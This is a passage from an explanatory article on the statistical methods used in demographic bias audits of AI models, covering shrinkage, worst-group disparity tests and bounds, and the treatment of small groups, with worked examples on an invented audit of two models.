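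They tested the idea on a study of coaching for a college admissions test in eight American schools. The largest estimated benefit was 28 points, with a standard error of 15. The eight estimates varied less than expected from their standard errors alone, so there was no sign of real differences between the schools. The hierarchical model reduced the 28-point estimate to 11.

Gelman and colleagues then simulated 1,000 such studies in which the true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the studies, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5% of the studies, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. The model had no extra information about the size of the effects.

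Partial pooling can also detect more differences than correction for multiple tests when the true differences are large. Gelman and colleagues compared mathematics scores across American states, where real differences are much larger than the noise. The hierarchical model found clear differences in more comparisons than a procedure that controlled the false discovery rate. Bonferroni and similar methods widen intervals according to the number of tests alone, while the amount of partial pooling depends on how much the estimates vary.

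However, pooling protects only the effects that the model pools. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general claims, cites this argument to justify making no further correction. Its hierarchical model includes random effects for participants and for the scientific conclusions they read. These pool the averages of participants and conclusions, but they don't shrink a comparison between groups unless the model also gives the group differences a common distribution. Similarly, an audit that pools résumés but estimates each demographic coefficient separately wouldn't shrink those coefficients. Tamkin and colleagues' model does pool the demographic effects across decisions.

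A second objection is that true zeros may be more common in language models than in schools. In one dispatch scenario, about a witnessed assault, the gap between the male and female versions was exactly zero for all eleven models in both languages. Effects that are mostly zero with a few large exceptions don't follow a normal distribution, which is the main assumption of the simple hierarchical model.

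The results can also depend heavily on the prior. Van Zwet and Cator acknowledge that the Bayesian approach relies on specifying it correctly. Hayashi (2025) finds that the hyper-prior, the distribution assumed for quantities such as τ, also substantially affects the results. In an audit, the people who choose the prior may have an interest in the outcome. A developer could make almost any coefficient look harmless by assuming a small enough τ.

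Statisticians also disagree about whether a Bayesian analysis needs to account for selection, and Mudd and colleagues summarise both positions. Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that it doesn't, because the analysis already uses the observed data and the selection adds no information. Later work showed that the answer depends on how the selected results arose. If an auditor estimates many effects drawn from the assumed prior and reports the large ones, the analysis needs no adjustment. If several auditors measure the same effect and only the significant results are published, it must model the selection. An analyst who pools published bias coefficients is often in the second situation, where a hierarchical model without a term for publication selection would overstate τ.

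### Real gaps that pooling hides

The strongest reason for caution is that pooling can make the estimate for one unusual group much worse, because it aims to reduce the total squared error across all the effects. Charles Stein proved in 1955 that the usual estimates are not the best possible by this measure once there are three or more of them, a result that "shocked the statistical world", according to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*.

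Suppose a model has a true gap of 1.5 points on one coefficient and none on the other 19. The true τ² is then 1.5²/20 = 0.1125, and the shrinkage factor is 0.31. An estimate of 1.5 points would shrink to 0.47, so pooling would understate the real gap by about two thirds. In the same case, the unadjusted largest-significant score is much closer to the true gap, averaging about 1.52 when audits that give zero are included.

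Estimates for small groups shrink even more because they are noisier. If the affected group had a quarter as many ratings, its standard error would be 1.0 point and its shrinkage factor 0.10. The same estimate of 1.5 points would become 0.15, and readers would think the model treated this group a third as badly as a larger group with the same gap. The auditor should therefore also publish the unshrunken coefficients and their intervals, and use a worst-group bound for any claim about the most affected group.

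Heavy-tailed priors reduce this problem. They allow for a few effects far larger than the rest, so they leave very large estimates almost unchanged. Mudd and colleagues use such a prior in their Bayesian hybrid shrinkage, developed for online experiments at Meta. Instead of one τ² for every effect, it gives each effect its own prior variance based on the size of its estimate:

v_j = (b_j² + τ²)/4

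shrunken estimate = b_j · v_j/(v_j + SE²)

The table shows the results of both methods on the invented audit, using the true value of τ. In the first row, the largest estimate equals the average largest estimate for an unbiased model.

| True gap on one coefficient | Its estimate | Ordinary pooling | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.09 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.47 | 1.05 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 1.62 |
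| 5.0 | 5.00 | 4.17 | 4.82 |

Hybrid shrinkage preserves real gaps much better but removes only about half of a false one. Because the estimate helps set its own prior, a chance error in it also weakens the correction that should remove that error. For Model A, the hybrid estimate would be 0.82 points instead of 0.17. We can't tell from the data which method is better, because that depends on how common large isolated gaps are.

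Mudd and colleagues compared the original estimates from 167 Meta experiments with the results when the company later repeated them with new participants. Ordinary pooling reduced the average error by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. In their simulations, ordinary pooling did best when the normal prior was correct, but it did worse than no correction when effects were very heavy-tailed. Claude's results in the loitering scenario suggest that effects in bias audits can be heavy-tailed too. An auditor could check this by re-estimating a large set of coefficients from new data, as Meta did with its experiments.

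Group-level predictors can also protect real gaps. These are known features of the effects, such as the attribute or task they concern, and the model uses them to pull each estimate towards those for similar effects. Gelman and colleagues warn against treating, for example, 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and race as interchangeable. Putting age effects in hiring and gender effects in lending into one pool is a similar mistake.

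Suppose that A's 1.30 points is a penalty for older applicants in hiring, and that their penalties in the other three tasks are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 points. The four average 0.90 points with a standard error of 0.25, which is strong evidence of age bias. Pooling all 20 coefficients together ignores this pattern and shrinks the estimated hiring penalty to 0.17 points. A model that pools the tasks within each attribute first, and then the attributes, would estimate it at about 0.55 points if the other four attributes averaged zero. This model would give the same estimate for all four tasks because the four age coefficients vary less than noise alone would produce.

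The same approach can improve estimates for small intersectional groups. A statistical model could pull the estimate for older Black women towards the sum of the age, race and gender effects instead of towards zero. If those effects are well measured, this makes the group's estimate more precise without assuming that the model being tested treats the group fairly. But the estimate of any penalty specific to the combination would still shrink towards zero, and detecting such a penalty would require more ratings of older Black women.

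## Measuring the worst-treated group with its uncertainty

Pooling or averaging coefficients can hide a severe penalty for one group. Suppose one model has a true gap of 0.3 points on each of its 20 coefficients, while another has 19 gaps of 0.1 points and one of 4 points. The average gap is 0.30 points for the first model and 0.295 for the second, so an average would rank the second as slightly fairer even though it penalizes one group by 4 points.

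Minimax fairness is the principle of judging a model by the group it treats worst. An auditor who follows it wants to know the worst-group disparity, the true gap for the group that the model treats most differently from the reference. The largest-significant score overstates this disparity when the audit is noisy, but the disparity is still worth measuring, and there are better ways to test or bound it.

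### The largest difference between any two groups

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, used minimax fairness to justify reporting a maximum. They gave four small language models short patient cases that varied the patient's race and gender, and asked yes-or-no questions about pain medication, specialist referral and medical imaging. For each question, they took the largest difference in the probability of "yes" between any two groups, then averaged these maxima over the questions.

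For Llama 3-OpenBioLLM, a medical model, the largest difference between groups exceeded 15 percentage points on 6 of 10 imaging questions and reached 35 points on one. Yet no two groups differed significantly across all the questions. Both results can hold because a model can favour a group on one question and disfavour it on the next, so that large gaps cancel overall. But noise alone would also make the largest difference positive. If eight groups are treated identically and their averages have equal, independent errors, the largest difference between any two is still, on average, 2.85 standard errors of a single group's average. Averaging the largest differences over many questions reduces the variability of the result but not its expected size.

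The largest difference also doesn't quite match minimax fairness. A developer could reduce it by treating the best-treated group worse, which would help nobody. An auditor should therefore report the worst-treated group's outcome as well as how far it is from the other groups' outcomes.

### The gap that chance would produce

A medical imaging study by Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, compares each observed gap with the gap expected from chance alone. The researchers built 117 models that detect findings such as pneumonia in chest X-rays, and measured how well each one worked for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. They define the gap as the highest group value minus the lowest, which is never negative and hardly ever zero. To find the gap expected by chance, they

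1. drew patients at random with replacement, keeping all of a patient's images together;
2. calculated each group's value in the resample and subtracted the same group's value in the original data;
3. took the largest of these differences minus the smallest;
4. repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

This recentred bootstrap keeps only the sampling error, as Romano and Wolf's method does. The p-value is the share of resamples whose recentred gap is at least as large as the observed gap.

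The table shows the results for race in the two hospitals that recorded it. Ranking performance is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the finding than to a random image without it. The false positive rate is the share of images without the finding that the model flags.

| Hospital and measure | Median gap | Median gap expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
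|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, ranking performance | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 of 117 |
| First hospital, false positive rate | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 of 117 |
| Second hospital, ranking performance | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 of 117 |
| Second hospital, false positive rate | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 of 117 |

The third column shows that chance would produce most of the 0.060 gap in ranking performance, so that gap is weak evidence of bias. The gaps in false positives are much larger than chance would produce, especially in the first hospital, where the median gap is 12 extra false positives per 100 healthy images.

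The test can miss real gaps. When Lotfinia and colleagues added enough noise to one group's scores to produce a median ranking gap of 0.078, the test detected a difference only 64% of the time. They therefore report the critical effect size next to each non-significant result. This is the smallest observed gap that would have been significant before multiple-testing correction. For ranking performance in the first hospital, the median critical effect size was 0.082.

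Their confidence intervals for the gaps are less useful because they come from resamples that weren't recentred. For one model that detects collapsed lungs, the ranking gap across all hospitals was 0.041, with an interval from 0.017 to 0.112, but the recentred test found no evidence of a difference (adjusted p = 0.54). The interval excludes zero only because a maximum minus a minimum can't be negative.

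Resampling patients instead of images also makes chance gaps less likely to appear significant. When the researchers shuffled race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance, a test that treated images as independent found a significant gap in false positives 52% of the time. Resampling patients reduced this to 5%. Repeated answers about one profile in a language model audit are like repeated images of one patient, so the auditor should resample whole profiles.

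The worst-treated group can depend on the measure. In the first hospital, White patients had the highest false positive rate in 75 of the 117 models, while Hispanic patients had the lowest detection rate in 61. An auditor who looks at both measures and reports the more striking gap adds another selection step.

In the invented audit, the same kind of test would compare each model's largest absolute coefficient with the 1.09 points that an unbiased model would show on average. Model A's 1.30 points is somewhat higher (p = 0.17), and Model B's 0.95 points is lower (p = 0.69).

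### Bounds that hold for every subgroup

A test of the largest gap doesn't show which groups are affected or how large their gaps could be. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives bounds on the gap for every subgroup in a large collection, including overlapping ones such as women and women under 25. The bounds hold simultaneously, so the bound for the worst-treated group is still valid when the auditor picks that group after seeing the results.

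Their method resamples the whole dataset many times. For each resample, it calculates how far each group's disparity has moved from its original estimate, rescales these errors to make large and small groups comparable, and records the largest. If t is the 95th percentile of these largest errors, the lower bound in the version they recommend is

lower bound = estimated disparity − t · SD / √p

Here SD is the standard deviation of the outcome in the whole dataset, and p is the group's share of the data. Upper bounds use a similar formula. The bounds can be tighter than Bonferroni's because every resample contains the overlaps between groups.

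The formula applies only to groups above a minimum share, which the auditor chooses (1% in the paper's examples). Below that minimum, the margin grows much faster as the share shrinks, so a group with half the minimum share gets a margin four times as wide as a group at the minimum. Without this rule, errors in tiny groups would determine t and make the bounds unreliable for every group.

The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In simulations with a target of 90%, the rescaled bounds were all correct in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 or 200 observations, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. The bounds are therefore probably slightly too narrow for an audit with a few hundred observations.

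The highest of the lower bounds is also a lower bound on the worst-group disparity. For auditors who want a list of problems to investigate, Cherian and Candès offer a more lenient method that flags groups while controlling the false discovery rate. It tests whether a disparity exceeds a chosen tolerance, so it doesn't flag a tiny but precisely measured gap. They proved that the method works for yes-or-no outcomes, even when groups overlap, if the auditor knows the target value in advance. They expect it to work more generally.

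They applied it to the COMPAS risk scores of 6,781 defendants. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average, and allowed a false discovery rate of 10%. The method flagged nearly every group under 25. Among African-American defendants, it also traced the high false positive rate to the younger ones. Reporting only the worst group would have missed this pattern.

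### Averaging over the worst share of groups

Estimating a maximum becomes expensive when there are many groups. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, proved that any reliable test for a largest gap of at least ε, with equally common groups, needs a number of observations proportional to

number of groups / ε²

They propose testing the conditional value-at-risk instead, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. The auditor picks a share of the groups, such as the worst quarter, and averages their gaps. With 20 equally weighted groups, the worst quarter gives the average of the five largest gaps, the worst twentieth gives the largest gap, and choosing all groups gives the ordinary average.

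For a fixed share and a fixed ε, the number of observations needed to test this average grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. With 10,000 groups, that means a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. The test saves data by not estimating each group's average separately. It estimates the variance between groups, a relative of τ², and relies on the inequality

variance between groups ≥ (share of groups) × (average gap in that share)²

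This holds because the average of squared gaps is at least the square of their average. A group can contribute to the variance estimate once it has two observations. With n observations spread over G groups, there are about n²/(2G) pairs from the same group, so such pairs start to appear once n is around √G. An auditor who can choose whom to sample can do better by sampling only from a random subset of groups, because the required number of observations then no longer depends on G.

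The saving comes with drawbacks. The test only distinguishes an average gap of zero from one of at least ε, and it neither estimates the gap nor identifies the groups. The average can also dilute a severe gap. If one of 20 groups has a gap of 2 points and the others have none, the worst quarter averages only 0.4 points. Averaging the five largest estimates also doesn't remove the selection effect. In the invented audit, an unbiased model's five largest coefficients would average about 0.8 points in size, compared with 1.09 for the largest.

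The method in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) needs still less data, because the number of records required grows only with the number of attributes. It compares each subgroup's share of two datasets, such as accepted and rejected applicants. For ten yes-or-no attributes, which define up to 59,049 subgroups, the paper's formula requires about 19,500 records in each dataset to show with 95% confidence that the largest true discrepancy is at most 0.1 above the observed one.

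This works partly because small groups hardly affect the measure. Suppose a model rejects half of all applicants, including every member of a group that makes up 2% of applicants. The group is then 4% of the rejected and 0% of the accepted, so the discrepancy is only 0.04, well within the margin of 0.1.

### Tests that adapt to group size

The usual formula for a standard error can fail in small groups. If a model rejects all eight members of a group, the estimated variance of their outcomes is zero, as if eight people were enough to know the rejection rate exactly. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, therefore use one of two tests to compare a group's rate of favourable decisions with everyone else's. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions, the test is an ordinary one based on the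 normal distribution. Otherwise, it is a Bayesian test that starts from a flat prior, simulates plausible rates from the data, and checks whether an interval containing 95% of the simulated differences excludes zero.

They also calculated how large a group must be for any result to be significant. If 30% of the population gets an unfavourable decision, a group of ten needs at least six such decisions to show a disadvantage. At 50%, it needs nine. At 90%, even a group whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 people, because the chance that 35 people are all rejected at the general rate is 0.9³⁵ = 2.5%, the usual limit for one side of a two-sided test.

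The procedure tests each group at the 5% level without correcting for the number of groups, so it doesn't account for an auditor choosing the worst one to report. A Bonferroni correction for 20 groups lowers the limit from 2.5% to 0.125% and raises the minimum size in the last example from 35 to 64 people.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their tests with a common rule that flags any gap above 10 percentage points. The rule flagged one small group in about half of 20 random splits of the COMPAS data, while their test never flagged it. This stability is an advantage, but it is partly due to the test's limited ability to detect anything in such a small group.

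### Counting only the part beyond the interval

A significance test gives a yes-or-no result, so using one brings back the jump at the threshold. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a continuous alternative called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. Model A's largest coefficient has an ordinary interval from 0.32 to 2.28 points, so its excess is 0.32 points. Model B's interval contains zero, so its excess is 0.

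The jump disappears. If an estimate moved from 1.95 to 1.97 standard errors, the excess would rise only from 0 to 0.005 points.

The published score averages the excess over all groups and doesn't correct the intervals for the number of groups. Because of the averaging, an unbiased model in the invented audit would score only about 0.01 points on average, but the score can also stay small when there is a severe gap. If one coefficient had a true gap of 2 points and the other 19 had none, the average score would be only 0.06 points.

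An auditor concerned with the worst-treated group might therefore use the maximum excess instead. With uncorrected intervals, this reintroduces the selection effect, as the table shows for an unbiased model with 20 coefficients.

| Score | Chance of a non-zero score | Average score when non-zero (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest significant coefficient | 64% | 1.2 |
| Largest excess, ordinary intervals | 64% | 0.24 |
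| Largest excess, simultaneous intervals | 5% | 0.14 |

Using the excess makes false scores much smaller but no less frequent. If the intervals are also simultaneous, false scores become rare and the largest excess is a valid lower bound on the worst-group disparity. This bound is 0 for both Model A and Model B.

A lower bound is a poor estimate of the disparity. A true gap of 1.5 points has an average excess of only 0.56 points with ordinary intervals. With 16 times as many ratings, the same model would have an average excess of about 1.25 points. A low excess can therefore reflect either a fair model or a small audit. In a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* used half the data to test about 31 overlapping groups. On average, only 0.3 groups had a significant gap after correction. Many of the groups had so few people that this result is weak evidence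 about whether the model treated them fairly.

The paper also uses a similar rule to train fairer models, mainly penalising gaps that the training data support. It acknowledges that a real gap in a small group can then go uncorrected for lack of evidence.

### The conflict over small groups

The choice of measure determines who is harmed by missing data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly groups become small as attributes are combined. Three attributes with two values each, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities give 2,592 combinations. In a group of one person, a classifier's accuracy can only be 0% or 100%, so point estimates will show extreme disparities almost everywhere.

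One response is to multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, so that noisy gaps in tiny groups count for little. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups, which often include people who already face discrimination. If weighted gaps of up to 0.01 are allowed, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, even if the model is wrong about every member. They argue that a fairness measure should hold all groups to the same standard, apply one idea of fairness consistently, and not discourage data collection.

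Two measures of how well a model performs for its worst group illustrate these requirements. The optimist's measure uses the upper end of each group's confidence interval for performance, so the model counts as adequate until the data show otherwise. The pessimist's measure uses the lower end, so the model counts as inadequate by default. Because good performance means a small disparity, the optimist's measure corresponds to a lower bound on the disparity and the pessimist's to an upper bound.

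The next table shows how the two bounds change with the number of ratings in the invented audit. It assumes that the auditor named the group in advance, that the estimate equals the true gap, and that each bound has 95% confidence.

| Number of ratings | True gap 1.5 points: lower bound | True gap 1.5 points: upper bound | No true gap: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 320 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
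| 5,120 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

If regulators judged models by the lower bound, a developer with a biased model would do best to stop at 80 ratings. Using the upper bound instead would give developers a reason to collect more data whether or not their models were biased.

Himmelreich and colleagues tested whether the optimist's measure discourages data collection. They trained models on growing portions of 18 benchmark datasets and found that the measure generally improved with more data. But the models also tended to perform better because they had more data to learn from. The finding therefore offers little reassurance about audits of a finished language model, where more ratings make the measurement more precise but don't improve the model.

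Upper bounds also have a disadvantage, because they make a fair model look suspect if the auditor couldn't find enough people from a group. This is a serious problem in medicine, where auditors are limited to existing patients. The imaging study had 10,972 White test patients but only 552 Hispanic ones. The problem matters less for language models, where extra ratings are usually cheap.

A claim that a model harms a group should rest on the lower bound, and a claim that it doesn't should rest on the upper bound. Publishing both bounds prevents a developer from presenting a lower bound of zero as proof of fairness.

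### A report on models A and B

A report on the invented audit could begin with a table that describes both the full set of 20 coefficients and the largest one. The last column shows the averages that an unbiased model would produce in the same audit.

| Measure (points) | Model A | Model B | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the 20 estimates (root mean square) | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
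| Estimated spread of true effects, τ (95% interval) | 0.19 (0 to 0.59) | 0.11 (0 to 0.55) | 0.11 |
| Largest coefficient, absolute (simultaneous 95% interval) | 1.30 (−0.21 to 2.81) | 0.95 (−0.56 to 2.46) | 1.09 |
| Upper bound on the worst-group disparity (95% confidence) | 2.12 | 1.77 | 1.91 |

An appendix should list every coefficient with its sign, group, task, standard error and number of usable ratings. Readers could then check any group that concerns them, and other researchers could pool the results.

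The report should also compare the models directly. Suppose both models' largest coefficients are penalties for older applicants in hiring, and they differ by 0.35 points. The 95% interval for that difference, −1.04 to 1.74 points, applies only if the auditor named this comparison in advance. If the auditor chose it from the 20 possible comparisons after seeing the results, the simultaneous interval is −1.78 to 2.48 points.

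The same format would also show a real problem. If Model A's penalty were 2.40 points, its simultaneous interval would run from 0.89 to 3.91, and the auditor could report a worst-group disparity of at least 0.89 points.

For the actual results, the summary could read as follows:

> Neither model showed a demographic effect that we can distinguish from chance. The worst true gap is probably no larger than 2.12 points for Model A and 1.77 points for Model B. After correction for 20 tests, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.9 points but only a 15% chance of detecting a gap of 1 point. The results don't support ranking one model above the other.
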